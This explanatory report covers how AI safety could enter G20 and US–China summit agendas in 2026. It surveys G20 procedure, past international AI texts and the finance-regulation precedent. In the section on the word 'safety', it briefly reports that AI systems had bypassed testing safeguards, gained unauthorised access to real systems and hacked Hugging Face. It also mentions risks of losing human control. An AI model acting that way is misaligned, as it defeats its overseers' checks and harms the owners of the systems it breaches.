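# Raising AI safety at the G20 and in US–China summits

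## How summits take up a subject and what AI safety means

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI), whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. In 2026 heads of government discussed it at meetings where finance and critical minerals (rare earths and similar materials that industry and defence need and few countries supply) were already established subjects. The Group of Twenty (G20) brings the leaders of large economies together once a year, next in Miami in December 2026. The presidents of the United States and China, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, also meet directly, and had done so three times in 2026 by early December. Subjects get onto the agenda of a G20 summit and a US–China summit in quite different ways.

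### The G20

The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. In 2008, in the middle of a much larger crisis, it became a meeting of leaders as well. Nineteen countries belong to it: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina in the Americas; the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and Russia in Europe; China, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey in Asia; and South Africa and Australia. The European Union and the African Union are members too. Together they account for about 85 percent of world output and two-thirds of the world's people, by the figures in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?*

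The G20 has no charter, founding treaty, headquarters or permanent staff. The country holding the presidency does the work of a secretariat. It draws up the agenda in consultation with the other members, chairs the meetings and hosts the summit. According to the G20's website, the nineteen member countries are divided into five groups of at most four, and the presidency passes each year to a country from a different group. The United States took over on 1 December 2025. The US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) lists its chosen themes as lighter regulation, energy supply and new technologies.

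The "troika" of past, present and next hosts is supposed to provide some continuity. In a survey for the *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025) of South Africa's G20 Presidency, 20 of the 21 members responded, and fewer than half agreed that the troika had followed up earlier commitments effectively. The troika broke down in 2026 because Trump refused to invite South Africa, the previous host. The Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* warns that without the troika, the forum depends more on the preferences of whoever holds the presidency.

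The G20's work runs along two tracks. Finance ministers and central bank governors lead the finance track. The leaders' personal envoys, called sherpas, lead the sherpa track, which covers nearly everything else, from health to the digital economy. The South African review counted 21 working groups, 15 under the sherpas and six under the finance ministers. Bradlow writes in *The G20* that officials and policymakers hold more than 100 meetings during the year. In the review, four in five members said they were unhappy with the number of sherpa-track groups, compared with 15 percent for the finance track. AI usually comes up in the sherpa track, so a proposal on AI safety would join the more crowded track at a time when most members want fewer priorities. But several members said emerging technologies deserve more of the group's attention.

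The G20 decides by consensus. At the end of a summit the leaders issue a declaration that all members accept; if they cannot agree, the host can publish a chair's statement in its own name. In practice, a determined host can claim consensus and issue a leaders' declaration without every member's agreement. South Africa did this at Johannesburg in November 2025, when the United States boycotted the summit and Argentina would not endorse the text. The Star's *G20 declaration in defiance of US marks rare victory for multilateralism* (2025) treated the declaration as a success for the host.

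G20 declarations do not have the force of international law. Bradlow estimates that each government usually carries out most, but not all, of the points it has accepted. In the South African survey, 35 percent of members thought the G20 had been ineffective at implementing what it had agreed. Some of them still opposed stronger monitoring, arguing that governments agree to so much because the commitments are not binding. Anyone seeking a firm G20 commitment on AI safety faces the same trade-off between how binding a commitment is and how much governments will agree to.

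### Summits between two presidents

At a bilateral summit, the leaders endorse what officials have negotiated in the days and weeks beforehand, and each government then publishes its own account of the meeting, known as a readout. There is no rotating chair, and no third government can block a text.

Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 followed this pattern. The weekend before he arrived, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials and concentrated on setting up an incident channel, through which one government can warn the other of a serious AI incident, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI talks as part of a round of consultations on economics and trade. The presidents therefore received a nearly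 finished item from the same officials who were negotiating tariffs.

The readouts then differed in small ways. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit appeared late on Friday night, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the Chinese State Council's version, published the next day. The Americans announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", while the Chinese announced an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in November 2026". Both governments reported the incident channel. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text and the short notice in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still called it AI. Readers can place fair trust in a commitment that both governments have published, such as the channel, and less in one that only one side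 reports.

The two kinds of summit also overlap. Leaders hold private meetings alongside the G20, and these often attract more notice than the summit itself. Joe Biden, for example, had his first in-person meeting with Xi as US president at the 2022 Bali summit. In July 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had hollowed out the G20 agenda and saw Miami largely as a setting for such a meeting.

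### From a ministry's proposal to a leaders' text

Suppose the digital ministry of a mid-ranking G20 member wants every member government to report serious AI accidents to the others on a common form.

The ministry must first persuade its own leader's sherpa, who negotiates for the country throughout the year, and then win the host's support. Working groups discuss what the presidency puts in its issues notes, which, as Bradlow describes them, combine unfinished business from earlier years with whatever the new host wants to add. A host that dislikes the accident form can block it without arguing against it, by leaving it out of the notes or by running no working group in which it would fit. The American presidency of 2026 built its programme around four groups, on regulation, energy, technology and trade. An item dropped this early usually leaves no public record, so outsiders may never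 learn that anyone proposed it.

If the host lets the proposal through, officials from the members' ministries go over its wording in a working group, which invited countries and international organisations also attend. The proposal can lose its content at this stage without anybody rejecting it. For example, "will report accidents" may become "will exchange experience, as appropriate", and the form may be moved to an annex. The group's chair reports to the ministers' deputies, who try to narrow the remaining disagreements before the ministers meet.

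At the ministers' meeting, a single objection is enough to keep the item out of a joint text. If the ministers all agree, they issue a communiqué; otherwise the chair writes a summary, which may mention the accident form but commits nobody else to it. Even proposals the host backs can fail at this stage. The Lowy Institute notes that when G20 trade ministers met in Milwaukee in autumn 2026, they condemned the use of food as a weapon of trade but reached no consensus on forced labour, and that an American-backed proposal on excess industrial capacity also failed. The finance ministers' meeting in Asheville a month earlier ended in a chair's statement that recorded China's objections to several paragraphs.

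The sherpas then draft the leaders' declaration from what the ministers have submitted. Space is limited, and the South African review urges future hosts to keep declarations brief and to limit them to a few strategic commitments. An accident form that got through its own ministerial meeting can still be weakened, or dropped to make room for debt relief or energy. allAfrica reported that South Africa had wanted stronger language on taxing billionaires at Johannesburg than the leaders accepted. The Miami Focal, a local outlet, reports in *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026) that the last sherpa meeting before the Miami summit runs from 10 to 12 December, to settle any remaining disagreements.

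Even then, a government can walk out. South African officials told New India Abroad that Argentina quit the Johannesburg negotiations just before the envoys adopted the draft. The host can continue without the objector, as South Africa did, or cut the disputed paragraph. A paragraph on AI accidents is easy to give up on the last night, even if one digital ministry cares greatly about it.

Even if the leaders adopt the item, it could lapse, because the next presidency starts a new agenda. From 2008 to 2016, for example, G20 leaders regularly repeated a promise to introduce no new protectionist measures. In 2017, during Trump's first term, they reaffirmed open markets but dropped earlier pledges to roll back existing barriers, as the Congressional Research Service's *The G-20 and International Economic Cooperation* (2017) records. The accident form would therefore need support from the host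 nearly every year.

### Four things that go by the name of AI safety

Diplomats use the term "AI safety" for at least four problems, and a government eager to discuss one may refuse to discuss another.

Misuse means that a criminal or terrorist uses an AI system to do harm, for instance to break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that small groups or even individuals could gain capabilities "once restricted to advanced state laboratories", and argues that neither China nor the United States benefits from such a future. Misuse is probably the easiest of the four problems for rivals to raise with each other, because the culprit is a third party.

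AI accidents can happen without anyone intending harm, as when a system gives a wrong answer that somebody relies on or takes an action its operators never intended. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, list such "AI reliability failures" alongside cyber threats and weapons-related misuse as fit subjects for talks between the two countries. Between rivals, one side may also mistake an accident for an attack, which is the situation an incident channel is meant for. The Tsinghua centre says that a mistrustful government could easily read a cyber incident involving AI as deliberate escalation.

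Loss of human control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Much of the worry concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of that process if nothing constrains it (quoted in Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Fudan University quotes President Xi as wanting to ensure that AI "remains under human control at all times", while President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity (ChinaTechNews.com, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026).

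Military use differs from the other three because a state intends the harm, or at least intends to be able to cause it. It covers autonomous weapons, unmanned systems and the role of AI in nuclear decisions, all of which *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (Xiao, 2026) counts among the fast-rising risks. These issues belong more to arms control than to AI safety in the strict sense, but diplomats still mix the two, partly because they share a vocabulary. "Human control" can mean that an officer approves each strike or that engineers can still shut a system down, so two governments could put the phrase in their readouts and mean different things by it. A pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear launches would also do nothing to stop a terrorist from using a capable model on a laptop.

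### Frontier models, open weights and "super intelligence"

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it behaves. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can then download and run it, and the developer cannot take it back. This matters for diplomacy because a government can put pressure on a company that runs its model on its own servers, but it has no comparable way to control thousands of private copies.

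AI developers usually use "super intelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but in American official usage it now means AI of any kind. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the change covers federal documents and communications. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December. An "SI incident" in an American readout may therefore be a failure of an ordinary AI system.

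By late 2026 the best models could do a day's skilled programming without help and had settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Such models can help people attack computer networks as well as defend them, and Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda at the talks in Washington that September. Rivalry also played a part. Chinese state media and commentators said the Americans had asked for the talks because they feared China was pulling ahead.

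### The calendar for 2026

The Shenzhen meeting took place around the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies. The G20 Research Group's *Road to the 2026 Miami Summit* (2026) lists the dates of the G20 ministers' meetings, and Ceballos's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) gives the dates of the leaders' summit.

| Date | Meeting | Place |
|---|---|---|
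| 13–15 May | Trump's state visit to China | Beijing |
| 31 August–1 September | G20 finance ministers and central bank governors | Asheville, North Carolina |
| 1–2 September | G20 innovation ministers | Chapel Hill, North Carolina |
| 14–16 September | G20 energy ministers | Houston, Texas |
| 23–25 September | Xi's state visit to the United States | Washington |
| 30 September–1 October | G20 trade ministers | Milwaukee, Wisconsin |
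| 30–31 October | G20 foreign ministers | Atlanta, Georgia |
| November | APEC leaders; Trump and Xi | Shenzhen |
| 14–15 December | G20 leaders | Miami, Florida |

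## What governments have already agreed about AI

Governments accepted at least fifteen international texts on AI between 2019 and November 2026. Only two are treaties, and neither includes both the United States and China. Both countries have accepted six of the other texts, all voluntary. A diplomat who wants AI safety in a leaders' declaration will usually start from those six, because governments find it easier to repeat wording they have already accepted than to agree to new wording.

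### The G20 principles and their source

The oldest shared text began in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States but not China. OECD members and six other countries adopted a Recommendation on AI on 22 May 2019. On 9 June, the G20's trade and digital economy ministers endorsed its principles at a meeting in Tsukuba, Japan (Informa Connect, *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). China, as a G20 member, thereby accepted them too.

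The G20 ministers endorsed five principles. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* lists "robustness, security and safety" among them, along with aims such as transparency and accountability. Under the safety principle, an AI system should work properly throughout its life and pose no unreasonable safety risk, even when someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. This covers accidents and some misuse, but the ministers wrote nothing about people losing control of a system, which few governments were discussing in 2019.

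In the annex to their statement, the ministers of the G20 (2019) wrote that the group "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" a second set of recommendations. In diplomatic usage, a government that takes note of something acknowledges it without necessarily approving it. The G20 therefore endorsed a description of good AI systems but stopped short of endorsing the recommendations addressed to governments, which cover matters such as research funding and international cooperation.

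Like other G20 texts, the principles are not legally binding. CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20* argues that voluntary OECD texts can still matter a great deal, citing the OECD's privacy guidelines, which underlie many national privacy laws. The example is fair, but the guidelines date from 1980 and many of those laws came decades later.

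### Four summits on AI

The United Kingdom held the first global summit on the risks of AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, accepted the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not, through causes including misuse and problems of control. This is still the frankest description of the danger that the United States and China have both accepted. The signatories also promised to study these risks together and to develop national policies based on them. The declaration does not limit what anyone may build or require anyone to report anything.

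China took part in the ministers' meeting at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but signed neither of the texts that governments agreed there. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds, meaning levels of risk that a model should not pass without further safeguards. Sixteen companies also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. One of the sixteen was Zhipu AI of Beijing, so a Chinese company has accepted more specific duties on frontier models than the Chinese government has.

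At the Paris summit in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, France and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that the British found the statement short on "practical clarity" about global governance and thought it ignored national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back. A stronger text could have met the British objection but would have added to the American one.

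A few more signatories joined the statement afterwards. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* counts 62 and complains that the text commits them to no concrete measures, even on information integrity, the issue the organisation cares about.

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted the declaration in February 2026, a day later than expected. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91. *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI* (Bhavsar, 2026) summarises the declaration's seven pillars. One is secure and trusted systems, and most of the others concern access, economic growth, science and skills. Daily Sabah's *Global summit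 urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. That probably explains why an American administration that had refused to sign in Paris could sign in New Delhi.

### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one proposed by the United States and one by China. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. Both resolutions are recommendations, and neither covers military AI.

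The American resolution of March 2024 concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It encourages governments to support safeguards and testing for risks before systems are deployed. Negotiators tend to overlook that passage, but it means China has already accepted, in an American draft, the idea that developers should test their systems before release.

The Chinese resolution followed in July 2024 and deals with capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use AI. The United States accepted the resolution even though it also favours a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase China can cite against American export controls on advanced chips.

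In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two standing bodies on AI, which world leaders had asked for in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who assess the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026), from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe, reports that the panel warned in June that AI could do catastrophic damage, either through malicious use or "on its own". Governments had accepted a similar warning at Bletchley, though it did not mention AI acting on its own.

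The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting of governments that first convened in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. GDN Online reports that it was never meant to produce a treaty. Delegates discussed how countries might set rules. Most G20 members may see a paragraph welcoming the panel's findings as harmless, but the American vote in February suggests that Washington would resist it.

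The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must assess and reduce risks to them. They need not apply it to national security, and it does not cover defence. The Biden administration signed on the first day, but the convention's terms do not bind the United States unless it ratifies. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention is nearly useless for talks between Washington and Beijing because it rests on a view of democracy and rights that China does not share.

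### American and Chinese talks before 2026

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, on 15 November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI. According to the American readout, the talks were meant to address those risks and improve AI safety. The presidents also agreed to restore contacts between their armed forces, so the AI talks were part of a wider effort to repair relations.

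The US–China talks on AI took place once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and says the two sides discussed technological risks, global governance and their other concerns. They issued no joint statement. In separate accounts afterwards, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry, but neither delegation had the authority to settle the other's complaint.

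The change of president only partly explains why there was no second round. Fudan attributes the gap to the new Trump administration, which took office in January 2025 and never put a second round on the agenda, but none took place in the eight months after Geneva when Biden was still president. The quarrel over chips was already under way, and the Geneva round had left officials with no working group, shared document or date to keep to. The dialogue depended on both presidents wanting it, which made it easy to drop, and it lapsed until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks again.

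The one substantive result of the Biden years came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's agreement to the nuclear pledge was new, since the United States, Britain and France had already made it in 2022. Both governments published the nuclear statement, which is short and leaves little room for different readings. However, it does not cover AI that helps to detect an incoming attack or advises a commander on how to respond, and neither side gained any means of checking the other. According to Fudan, many observers took the statement as a sign that the AI dialogue could grow to cover wider strategic questions, but Biden left office two months later.

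### New groupings in 2026

In July 2026, China founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It is based in Shanghai and, under its founding agreement, aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on 16 July. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. No major Western democracy joined (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

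Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania also signed on 31 July, Fudan University reports. By November the organization had 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to a foreign ministry briefing recounted in a personal blog post, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). The figure is consistent with the earlier signings.

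WAICO is based on a treaty, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The ministry's stated priorities are practical cooperation and capacity-building in poorer countries, and it has announced no safety standard that members would have to meet. WAICO's membership matters more for the G20 than the treaty's text does, because China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia belong to both bodies. They could ask for a mention of WAICO in return for accepting a paragraph on safety, but the United States would be very unlikely to agree.

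In September, a different group of governments called for controls on frontier models. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, joined by the president of the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appears on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. They called for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation, and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Five of the G20's nineteen member countries signed (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey), so they and the Commission president have asked for much stronger measures than the G20 has ever adopted. Neither the United States nor China signed. Kazakhstan signed and is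 also a founding member of WAICO, so it might be useful as a go-between for the two groups.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, after a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories and states that the declaration remains open. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

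The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and said they would publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promised to install mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. All the parties committed to sharing information and building early warning systems, and they saw value in agreeing how to classify incidents. Some of the promises are weak. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, criticised the declaration for lacking teeth.

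The published versions also differ by a word. The Canadian text mentions urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The difference may be only a drafting slip, but anyone quoting the Paris Call in a later negotiation should check which version the other side has.

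Bessent, who negotiates with Beijing on AI, took part in the Paris meeting and knows what the declaration contains. But the United States did not sign it, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to go further. He spoke in Barbados at the close of a special summit on AI safety. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted UN members to develop a framework within a year for managing the risks, with independent and credible oversight. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime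 and basic requirements for oversight.

No government has to act on Guterres's call. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that he leaves office at the end of December, so he will not be there to press it. Trump had told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Roytburg reports. The deadline may be useful to a G20 negotiator only as a date to mention.

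### What Washington and Beijing have both accepted

| Text | Accepted by | Main content | Binding? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI, May 2019 | OECD members and six other countries | Principles for trustworthy AI | No | Yes | No |
| G20 AI Principles, June 2019 | G20 members | The OECD's five principles | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Joint study of frontier risks | No | Yes | Yes |
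| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | General Assembly, without a vote | Safeguards and testing for civilian AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration and ministers' statement, May 2024 | 10 and 27 countries, each with the EU | Work on risk thresholds | No | Yes | No |
| UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | General Assembly, without a vote | Help for poorer countries | No | Yes | Yes |
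| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | European and some other states | AI consistent with human rights | On states that ratify | Signed only | No |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over nuclear use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 countries at first | Inclusive and sustainable AI | No | No | Yes |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | General Assembly | Yearly assessment and discussion | No | Opposed the panel's appointments | Yes |
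| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first | Voluntary cooperation | No | Yes | Yes |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | 38 founding members | A body for cooperation and capacity-building | On states that ratify | No | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, European Commission president | Mandatory testing, incident reporting | No | No | No |
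| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, early warning | No | No | No |

In the six shared texts, Washington and Beijing have both accepted that AI systems should be safe and secure, that frontier models could do catastrophic harm, that testing should come before deployment, that poorer countries need help, and that people must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The two governments have never both accepted mandatory testing, outside evaluators, capability thresholds, or any form of verification.

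The American side of this position is weaker than it looks, because Biden's government accepted four of the six texts, including Bletchley and Lima, the two with the most to offer on safety. Trump's governments accepted only the G20 principles, in his first term, and the New Delhi Declaration, in his second. An American official in Miami could easily dismiss Bletchley as the work of a previous administration. It would be more awkward to dismiss the phrase "robustness, security and safety", which the first Trump administration endorsed in the G20 itself. Xi has led China throughout, so Beijing can't dismiss any text it signed as the work of a previous leader.

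### The word "safety"

The word "safety" disappeared from the titles of the four AI summits after the first. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023. South Korea then held the "AI Seoul Summit", where leaders still adopted a declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI. France followed with an "AI Action Summit" and India with an "AI Impact Summit".

The summit programmes also shifted away from risk. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes risk at the Paris summit as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participating organisations presented company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the new *International AI Safety Report* was given a back room. The Paris statement did include a passage on trust and safety that commends the Bletchley summit, according to extracts collected by the website AI for Less Suffering.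 By the New Delhi summit, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), the focus had moved decisively from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits.

Institutions also dropped the word "safety" from their names. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network linking such institutes started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but the Paris Call refers to it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Testing continued under the new names, so negotiators may be able to keep the work going without using the word "safety".

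"Safety" returned to the titles in November 2026, with the Paris Call and then the special summit in Barbados, which issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Recent incidents had helped bring it back. Signatories of the September statement wrote that capable systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and Roytburg mentions that OpenAI's models had hacked the company Hugging Face that summer. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017.

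But the governments that brought the word "safety" back did so without Washington or Beijing. The Trump administration associates it with Biden and regulation. Some of China's partners have a different concern. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned the Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The ordinary Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so a Chinese official can accept "AI security" in an English text and publish the same word at home as for "AI safety". That ambiguity could help in talks with the Americans, who sign texts about "secure" and "trustworthy" AI more readily than texts about safety.

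## How finance and critical minerals won a lasting place at summits

Finance became a summit subject because banks collapsed and governments had to rescue them, and critical minerals became one because China could cut off materials that American factories needed. AI safety does not yet have a comparable reason to be on the agenda. AI has not caused a loss on the scale of the 2008 financial crisis, and neither the United States nor China can gain leverage by withholding safety from the other.

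### Two financial crises

In July 1997 Thailand gave up defending its currency, and panic spread to Indonesia, South Korea and other Asian economies. The Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies had dealt with earlier financial scares largely by themselves, but Japan was the only Asian member. The G7's finance ministers therefore created the G20 to bring in the larger emerging economies, along with a small Financial Stability Forum where regulators could share information. Both bodies met regularly and attracted little attention outside finance ministries.

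The next crisis began in the American mortgage market. The Financial Stability Board (FSB)'s *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) describes how the collapse of a few large institutions in 2007 and 2008 disrupted economies worldwide, and how rescues by governments and central banks pushed up public debt. Finance ministers could not commit their countries to so much spending and new regulation on their own. In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, President George W. Bush brought the G20's leaders to Washington. In April 2009 the leaders replaced the Forum with a stronger body, the FSB, and gave every G20 member a seat.

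The Asian crisis of 1997 did great damage, but mostly in countries that did not set the world's agenda, and it led only to a meeting of ministers. Leaders got involved only after a crisis hit New York and London. A serious AI accident confined to one or two middle-income countries could easily lead, as the Asian crisis did, to a new forum for officials and little else.

### How the Financial Stability Board works

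The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international institutions and the bodies that set financial standards. Its secretariat is in Basel, at the Bank for International Settlements, and its chair is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. It also consults about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). Its decisions are not legally binding. Members agree on recommendations by consensus, and each government then decides when and how to carry them out.

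For example, the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) work on banks that are "too big to fail" began at the Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, when G20 leaders asked it for ways to wind up a large failing financial firm with less disruption and less reliance on public rescues. Because the request came from presidents and prime ministers, officials in many ministries had a reason to work on the same problem at the same time.

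The FSB then wrote a standard setting out the powers that national authorities need to close a failing firm. The Basel Committee, a separate group of banking regulators, devised a method for identifying the banks whose failure would do the most harm worldwide. The leaders endorsed the package at Cannes in 2011, and the two bodies began publishing a list of such banks the same year. Each year it includes 29 or 30 banks, which must be able to absorb larger losses than others.

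Next, governments check one another's progress. The Financial Stability Board reviews individual countries and also compares all its members on a single reform. Its *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes taking part in peer review as an obligation of membership. For bank rules, the Basel Committee assesses whether a country has put the standard into its own law on time, whether that law matches the standard, and how much any difference matters. It publishes the results online.

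The FSB reports the results to the G20, and the findings inform its next round of work. G20 communiqués mentioned the Basel rules 27 times between 2009 and 2024, often to urge governments to finish carrying them out. Finance ministers who fall behind face no fine, but their colleagues can look up what is unfinished before the meeting, and the subject will come up again the next year whoever holds the presidency.

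### What it has achieved for banks

The best evidence of success concerns bank capital, the money from shareholders that takes the first losses when loans go bad. The Basel Committee's post-crisis rules, known as Basel III, measure it with a ratio:

common equity capital ratio = common equity capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Risk-weighting means a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a ratio of 7 percent can lose €7 billion before using up this capital.

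The Basel Committee found that large international banks had an average common equity ratio of 7.1 percent in June 2011, against a minimum of 4.5 percent. Its *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) gives an average of 13.9 percent for June 2025. The comparison is approximate because the two samples contain different banks. But within a consistent set of large banks, common equity capital rose by 152 percent over the same fourteen years, from €1,203 billion to €3,029 billion.

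The G20 can't take all the credit, because investors wanted safer banks after 2008 and national regulators would have tightened some rules anyway. But a common definition of capital let regulators compare banks across borders, and a common timetable made it harder for any one country to delay indefinitely. The reforms were tested in 2023, when several banks failed in the United States and a rival had to rescue Credit Suisse. The FSB, which is part of the system it is assessing, concludes in its review that the reforms already in force helped prevent a more severe crisis. Bailey, also an insider, has written that the shocks of recent years "have not undermined financial stability", as International Finance reports.

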